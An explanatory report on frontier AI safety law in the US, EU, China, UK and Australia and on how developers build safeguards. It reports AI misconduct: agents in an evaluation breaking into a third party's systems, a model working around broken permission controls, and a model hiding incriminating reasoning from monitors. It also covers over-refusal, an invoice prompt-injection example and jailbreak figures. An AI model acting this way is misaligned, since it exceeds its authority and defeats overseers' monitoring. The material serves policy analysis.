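California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but fall outside SB 53. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach California's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

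Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it protects the model from theft. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

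New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. It uses the same compute threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the same revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* reports that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. The penalties in both states are small relative to any large developer's revenue. California's go up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), and New York's go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's announcement.

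Neither law forbids the release of an unsafe model, although each legislature considered doing so. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the prohibition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

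In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill than its successor, SB 53. A state Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals would have required.

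Both laws mainly hold a company to its own promise, by requiring it to follow the framework it publishes. Suppose a developer commits to releasing a model only if people using it score below 25% on a test of biological tasks. It breaks the law if it releases a model whose users score 30%, while a rival that set its limit at 50% can lawfully release an identical model. The stricter limit creates more legal risk for the company that sets it, which gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A company can also relax its limit, although in California it must then publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also set their own limits, but they must justify the remaining risk to the AI Office.

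Plans do have one clear advantage over named features. If attackers find a way past a filter, a developer can change the filter and revise its framework without new legislation. Publishing them also lets outsiders compare companies' promises, and a false statement about catastrophic risk can itself lead to a penalty.

New York and California may tighten these laws without passing new statutes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. In California, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

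### Federal override

President Donald Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The order does not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress has passed no such act, and all the California and New York laws described here stand. Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while Trump kept warning states not to regulate it.

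State laws on frontier models look more likely to be overridden than those on children. The order asks for a proposed federal statute to replace conflicting state laws, but exempts child safety from that proposal. Some developers would also prefer one national rule. OpenAI supported California's auditing bills and, as Xinhua reports, urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do.

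### Test scores in China

China's national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have strong reasons to follow it. Services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before the public can use them, and the standard describes what a satisfactory assessment contains.

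The provider builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and puts the questions to its service:

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Required refusals | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard's best idea is to pair its last two tests, so that a service that refuses everything passes the test of required refusals but fails the test of wrongful ones. Suppose a provider blocks every question that mentions Tiananmen. The service will refuse to discuss the killings of 1989, as the standard requires, but it will also refuse to tell a tourist when the square opens. If filters like this block 16 of the 300 harmless questions, the service fails. No American or European law described so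 far sets a numerical limit on excessive caution.

The scores also depend on what the standard counts as harm. Its list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", then covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A high score can therefore mean that a service is good at avoiding racist answers, good at censorship, or both.

A model just below the 90% pass mark can still pass by chance. If 89% of its answers are acceptable overall, a random sample of 1,000 questions will still yield 900 or more acceptable answers about one time in six. A provider that may draw a second and third sample has a fair chance of eventually passing.

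Training for the test is a more serious weakness. The provider writes its own question banks, so it can train the model on the questions it will later draw, or on close variants. The model then learns to refuse those 500 questions, and its score is a poor measure of how it handles requests worded differently. Officials can reduce this problem by testing the service with their own questions, which the provider has not seen. A pass mark also counts every failure equally, although giving out one usable recipe for a nerve agent is worse than giving fifty rude answers.

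In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI that would require specific features in companions. Services would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, an hour sooner than New York requires. When a user explicitly threatens suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This would demand much more of operators than providing a hotline number, because they would have to keep trained staff available at all hours. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. The final rules may differ from the draft.

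### Online safety law in the United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to be safe by design, but legislators wrote it for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites, if it can generate pornography, or if users can share its output or their own chatbots with other users. Providers in scope must assess the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and reduce it through measures that can include changes to the service's design. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person and answers only from its training can fall outside the Act, even though it may be just as dangerous to a suicidal teenager. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content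 to all chatbots.

Australia regulates companion chatbots directly. Industry bodies draft codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registers and enforces them. Since March 2026 the codes have required providers to protect children from chatbots that produce sexually explicit material or encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Providers assess how likely their product is to generate such material, and those with risky products must check users' ages or keep the material away from everyone. Like a safety plan, the codes leave much of the design to the company, but they specify the harm to prevent, and the company cannot choose a weaker goal. Breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Enforcing the codes is harder than checking for a three-hour reminder, because the regulator has to find out what a chatbot will produce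 when a child talks to it.

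## How do providers turn duties into product features?

Before engineers can build a duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" into a product, the provider has to decide which of a model's abilities are dangerous, how it will recognise them in tests and what it will add to the product when they appear. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example because the company published a document at almost every stage.

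### From Article 55 to GPT-6 Astra

The main risk was cyberattack, one of four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to mitigate it. Measure 5.1 of the Code also requires that the safeguards withstand attacks on them, but lets the provider choose which safeguards to use.

The next stage is the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, and it also serves as the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires. It sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the highest tier if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected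 target, given only a general goal.

The summary is much vaguer about safeguards. OpenAI commits to matching them to the model's capability and to not releasing a model whose residual risk is unacceptable, but the summary doesn't specify safeguards for any tier. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a framework to outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will reach the next one. The public summary does neither, so the AI Office presumably has a fuller version.

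The top tier's wording closely matches the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model built an attack that, when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

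OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Five of them bear directly on cyberattacks:

- training that makes the model refuse more requests for harmful cyber help, including jailbreaks;
- stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk;
- classifiers, which are separate programs that check the traffic for abuse;
- a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop it;
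- limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, starting with a small group of testers.

A system card is the public report that a developer issues with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers the training, the monitor and the jailbreak tests, while the Model Report goes to the AI Office. Outsiders can therefore see which features Astra has and how some of them scored, but not the full argument that the residual risk is acceptable.

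This sequence does not prove that EU law produced the features. OpenAI justified the release under its Preparedness Framework, and *Path to Astra* doesn't mention the AI Act. An accident, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, also contributed. Agents in one of the company's cyber evaluations broke into a third party's systems, and the company then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI might well have built the same safeguards without Article 55. The law matters more if the company changes its mind about them, because it can freely rewrite a voluntary policy but must still justify the model's risks to the AI Office.

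### Where each safeguard sits

Providers put some safeguards in the model's parameters (its weights) and others in the software around the model or in the way they deal with customers. A safeguard's location largely determines whether it remains once someone downloads the model and runs it on their own computer.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Model or system? | Does it survive a download? |
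|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | Expert knowledge of weapons; sexual imagery | Model | Yes, until someone trains the material back in |
| Refusal training | Most kinds of harmful request | Model | At first, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Written specification of behaviour | Inconsistent or unintended behaviour | Neither; it guides the training | Only what the model learned from it |
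| Filters on inputs and outputs | Weapons, cyberattacks, sexual content | System | No, because the new operator can leave them off |
| Identity checks and staged access | Misuse of abilities that experts legitimately need | System | No |
| Limits on agents | Unauthorised, mistaken or hijacked actions | System | No, the new operator sets the limits |
| Age checks and crisis responses | Harm to children and people in distress | Both | Trained responses may; age checks do not |
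| Moderation tools for downstream providers | Harm in products built on the model | System | Only if the downstream provider installs them |

### Safeguards inside the model

A large model learns from trillions of words, so a company that wants to exclude instructions for growing a pathogen needs software to filter them out. A fast check, such as a search for technical terms, can flag suspicious documents. A slower classifier then scores them, and the company removes those above a chosen score. The cut-off has to be strict enough that the model can't piece the method together from the remaining fragments, but not so strict that the model also loses biology that a medical student needs.

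Data removal comes closest to the inherently safe design that Guide 51 puts first. But a user can paste a removed paper into the conversation, and an agent with a search tool may find it online. The company also has to choose what to remove before it knows what the finished model can do, and correcting a mistake may require retraining the model. Data removal probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

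Refusal training begins once the model can already write fluently. The developer collects dangerous requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about storing pool chemicals safely. The model writes several answers to each request, and a person or another model working from written rules scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without the harmless requests, the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

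OpenAI grades Astra on whether its whole response is safe, so the model need not refuse a sensitive request outright. It could help a novelist with a poisoning scene while leaving out the dose. OpenAI also trains its models to resist malicious instructions generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker.

Astra's stricter refusals for high-risk accounts depend on both the model and the system. The model has learned to refuse more when an account carries a warning, but the warning comes from OpenAI's systems. If someone downloaded a model trained this way, it would still have the learned behavior, but no warning would trigger it.

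The rules that graders apply can be based on a written specification of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the basis for the rest. A model should serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the best evidence of that, but it must stay within fixed limits set by OpenAI and remain under human oversight. The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

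Publishing a specification doesn't change the product. Astra came out before the October revision, but its system card describes how OpenAI applied the Model Spec to users under 18. OpenAI turned the principles into age-specific safety policies, trained Astra to follow them and tested the results. An inspector can check a specific rule, such as no romantic role-play with teenagers, by trying to make the model break it, but it is much harder to test whether a model shows enough "care". A specification that relies more on broad values may handle unforeseen cases better but give a regulator less to measure.

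### Filters and staged access

A filter is usually a smaller model that reads a request or a draft answer and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. Some filters read the main model's internal calculations as it works. OpenAI has used this kind against cyber abuse since GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitors both inputs and outputs and blocks a narrow class of harmful information.

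Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter interrupts mostly harmless ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95% of these conversations but also flags 0.5% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it catches.

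Closing every flagged account would therefore punish many innocent people. Anthropic chose a milder response for Claude Fable 5 and sends flagged biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, so that fewer people lose the better model when they ask about symptoms or lab results. A company can make such a change, or respond to a new jailbreak, without retraining the main model.

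Providers can also reduce false alarms by finding out who the user is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, so the difference in safety between them comes entirely from the system around the model. Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. At the September launch, Anthropic had a verification programme for life scientists and expected to open one for cybersecurity soon.

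All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can nevertheless use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. They benefit from the model's skill but can't ask it for whatever they like, so the narrow interface partly substitutes for an identity check.

Staged access also gives the company time to find problems while few people can exploit them. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber capabilities from its first testers to a wider group of defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Legitimate experts who are not yet in the programme cannot use those capabilities. Vetting gives little protection against someone who steals an approved user's password.

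### Limits on what agents can do

An agent can cause harm without writing anything forbidden, for example by deleting the wrong files. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and one invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different bank account. This trick, known as prompt injection, works if the agent treats those instructions as coming from its user.

The developer can train the model to ignore such hidden text, but the surrounding system offers stronger protection. The system can let the agent read invoices and draft payments without giving it the bank password, and require an employee to approve each payment to a new account. Even if the hidden text fools the model, the payment doesn't go through unless the employee is fooled too. But if the agent asks for approval two hundred times a day, the employee will probably stop reading the requests, so approval works best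 for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

Fixed limits cannot cover every case, so some companies also monitor the model's behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that detect unauthorised behaviour in the model's reasoning and actions and stop it automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then review the action and decide whether to continue. In products that other companies build through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops. A downstream provider therefore has to design its product to handle sudden interruptions, including some caused by false alarms.

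A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model revealing its plans there. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Withholding the bank password does not depend on what the model reveals, but the system must enforce the limit properly. Anthropic reports rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission controls to finish a user's task.

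### Age checks and crisis responses

A company can ask for a birth date, but users can easily lie. Checking an identity document requires sensitive data, and estimating age from how someone uses the product will sometimes mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. OpenAI applies its protections for minors to users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

OpenAI built some of these protections into the model by training Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with minors or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Others are in the surrounding system, which limits some sensitive content, suggests breaks after extended use and provides parental controls. This division resembles the one in California's Adam's Law, which lists behaviours to prevent as well as time limits and default settings. A downloaded model may retain its training on how to respond to teenagers, but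 it lacks the age check needed to identify them.

Crisis responses also combine the two. A simple system searches for words such as "suicide" and displays a hotline number. It misses someone who never uses the word but gives away their possessions and asks about the height of a bridge. OpenAI therefore tests Astra on conversations where usually no single message reveals the danger. It also runs these tests with "safety context", a system feature that brings together warning signs from different conversations.

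That feature may cause difficulties in New York from January 2027, when a new state law will restrict chatbots' use of health information that a minor disclosed in an earlier session. OpenAI could rely only on signals that do not count as health information, but those may be less useful in a mental health crisis.

### Help for downstream providers

The filters on a developer's own chatbot do not automatically cover the recruitment firm's product, so the developer can offer the firm a moderation tool to install. The firm sends text to the tool, which returns a score for each category of harm, such as threats or sexual content. The firm then decides which scores block the text and which alert an employee.

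A moderation tool catches an abusive message from an applicant, but it will probably miss a ranking that consistently puts women two places too low, because no single sentence in the ranking is offensive and the bias appears only when someone compares many results. A firm that uses the model to rank applicants still has to build its own safeguards for the risks specific to recruitment. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a moderation tool alongside the weights, but it cannot make anyone use it.

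Small firms also have fewer lawyers and engineers to work out what a legal duty requires, and some turn to free online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of these. The researchers ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The recommendations often restated the law instead of specifying which control to build or who should build it. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and may give firms a false sense of compliance.

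### How precise are the companies' frameworks?

Large developers write their own frameworks, which should tell engineers what to build when a model becomes more dangerous. Biological weapons are the easiest risk to compare across frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

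| Company | Capability that triggers a response | Promised response | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", access controls for trusted users, attack testing, rewards for finding jailbreaks, security controls | Details may change if protection stays as strong |
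| OpenAI | Giving novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release if residual risk is too high | No safeguard named for the tier |
| Google DeepMind | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A written safety case and a recommended level of security against theft; safeguards "may include" safety training, monitoring and user verification | Lower security is possible, for instance if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks |

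Anthropic is the most precise about safeguards because it names a type of filter and sets a minimum strength for it. It applied this commitment when it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Google DeepMind is more specific about model theft, and recommends stricter security for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with weapons. OpenAI gives clear examples of what a model can do at each tier, but specifies almost nothing about how it would respond.

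None of the three frameworks gives the test score at which a model would reach its biological threshold. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates a more measurable commitment. It is written for an imaginary developer under the Code. One cyber tier begins when a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against theft before it develops such a model, and must check users' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR does not recommend these specific measures and warns that they may be insufficient. But an outsider could check whether the developer had kept its promise, which is very difficult when a developer promises only "appropriate" measures.

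Anthropic and Google DeepMind also consider what their rivals do. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Its reason is that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Google DeepMind may treat a release as less risky if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public.

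The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it is weaker under the Code, which requires each signatory to justify the risk from its own model. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The AI Office would therefore look mainly to the compliance framework, even though the voluntary policy is better known.

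The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's policy goes somewhat further, with the aim of having independent experts review the company's risk reports.

All three companies are American or American-owned. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, including ones from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China or the EU. The list predates the latest versions of the three frameworks above. A European signatory of the Code may have an unpublished framework, since the Code requires a published summary only where it is necessary for dealing with systemic risks. Providers in China must meet the national standard's pass marks, which measure acceptable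 answers and refusals, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### The 2024 expert survey

Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on which measures they expected to work. The researchers collected measures from the literature and refined the list to 27 at a workshop in California. The experts came from AI safety and fields such as critical infrastructure, weapons and discrimination. They rated each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. They could also mark measures as technically infeasible, and they chose their preferred combination of up to ten.

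Eight measures stood out. The percentages are the share of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective, from the lowest to the highest across the four risks.

| Measure | Agreement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Organisational |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Organisational |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Organisational |
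| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% | Organisational |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Organisational |
| Governance structures such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | Organisational |
| Risk limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | Organisational |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Design feature |

Of the eight top-ranked measures, only filters are a product feature. Refusal training, data curation and staged access were among the 27 measures, but none made the top eight. One likely reason is that the ranking favoured measures that help against every risk. An auditor can check for both bias and help with weapons, but a filter detects a nerve agent recipe much more easily than a slightly unfair ranking of job applicants. Organisational measures such as audits reduce risk indirectly, because someone still has to fix the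 problems they find, such as a weak filter.

The survey recorded experts' opinions and did not measure reductions in harm. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Those assumptions favor audits and incident reports in particular, because both achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, so the survey included few of the people who would have to build the safeguards. At least 91% of the experts nevertheless considered each measure technically feasible.

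## How well do the safeguards work?

The experts in the 2024 survey predicted which measures would work. Developers and government testers have since measured how well several of them work, and filters have some of the most detailed published results. A tester can run the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off, a comparison that isn't possible for training data or identity checks.

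### Filters against jailbreaks

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one filter for users' messages and another for the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without filters and 4.4% with them.

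The 86% also measures how well refusal training works, because Anthropic had already trained the model to refuse. That training alone stopped only about one attempt in seven. The attempts were deliberate jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't show how often refusal training stops someone who simply asks for a dangerous recipe.

The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. Participants in a public challenge also found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many dangerous questions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs more than one answer.

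In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the previous generation of classifiers and built three successors. They gave paid attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack strategy counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

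| System | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
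| Final system, which also reads the model's internal calculations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Anthropic estimates that the system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model, so a large provider would struggle to argue that a filter of this kind is too expensive.

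There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two before it. If it had the same flaw rate as the two-stage system, attackers would have found an average of 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would have found one or none about one time in nine. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some of the rounds.

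The change in refusal rate also depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the final one. But the two intermediate systems had slightly lower rates than the final one.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

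Getting past a filter can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kinds that had defeated the older filters. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers are only partly reassured, because the large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

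### How long a jailbreak takes

The share of attacks blocked is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, because the attacker needs only one method that works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, therefore measures how long its experts take to find a method that works.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, though some systems had become much harder to break. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), describes an increase of about that size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

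Protection is very uneven. Davies reports that bypassing the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have evidently concentrated on the risks named in their safety frameworks, and a user who wants help with fraud or harassment may face little more than the model's trained refusals.

More capable models are not automatically safer. AISI found that capability, measured by general benchmarks, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies concludes that improvements in resistance come from engineering work on safeguards. This is useful to a regulator applying the Code of Practice, which requires robustness under attack. If a rival has a strong safeguard on a similar model, a provider with a weak one can't easily blame the technology.

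Seven hours is still less than a working day for an expert, and it delays only the first person to find a way around the safeguards. Once someone publishes the method, the next person needs only minutes, so a hosted provider's protection also depends on how fast it notices and responds. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Removing knowledge from open-weight models

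Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for models that people can download, at least in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on several models with 6.9 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, some of them on data stripped of text related to biological threats. The researchers tested the models on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, then tried to train that knowledge back in, as a hostile downloader would.

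The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what models could withstand when developers added the protection after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

These models were small by 2026 standards, so the study can't rule out that a much larger one could work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology.

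Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried the approach on hacking at a far larger scale. Its open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

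Without the data removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore gets a model that is much better at hacking than the one it replaced. This fits the expectation that data removal works better for biology than for hacking, although the biology and hacking results come from different tests and can't be compared directly.

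### Ten million requests a day

A hosted model can rely on filters, but dangerous requests are so rare that small differences in a filter's false alarm rate matter a great deal. A service might receive 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and use a filter that catches 95 of those. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless requests, close to the figure for Anthropic's first version, it blocks about 40,000 of them, and only about one blocked request in 420 is dangerous. At 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's final system, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, and about one blocked request in 54 is dangerous. For half of the blocked requests to be dangerous, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

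The filter also misses five dangerous requests a day, or more than 1,800 a year. Some of those come from people who keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 times is more likely than not to succeed. A 95% catch rate therefore offers little protection against such people unless the provider also notices repeated attempts from the same account and acts on them.

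An average error rate doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 1% of harmless requests concern biology and all of the wrongful blocks fall on those, the filter that blocks 0.4% of harmless traffic overall blocks 40% of harmless biology questions. A microbiologist would probably cancel the subscription, even though users who never ask about biology wouldn't notice the filter.

### Biologists and security researchers

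When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. But it later explained that at launch it had deliberately sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model.

Anthropic did not wait for a more precise filter because that would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. After the August 2026 update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

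Better engineering can remove only some of these refusals. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter based only on the request can't distinguish such a project from an attempt to cause harm, because the laboratory work may be identical. Knowing who is asking would help more than a better filter, and Anthropic now relies on vetted access for users with such projects.

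Part of the strength of cyber safeguards comes from restrictions that also hinder legitimate security research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the filter would block some benign and borderline work. The filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but intervenes more often than the one on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Users may still search source code for vulnerabilities without special access, which limits the effect on people who repair software. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and in June 2026 it judged Fable 5's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

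Few of these refusals come from the trained model. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights with looser filters, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the safety rules in its chatbot's standing instructions improved the results.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide or self-harm, and that new instructions in its chatbot largely fixed the problem. A firm that uses the API to build a companion chatbot on the same model may still have the problem unless it writes and tests its own instructions.

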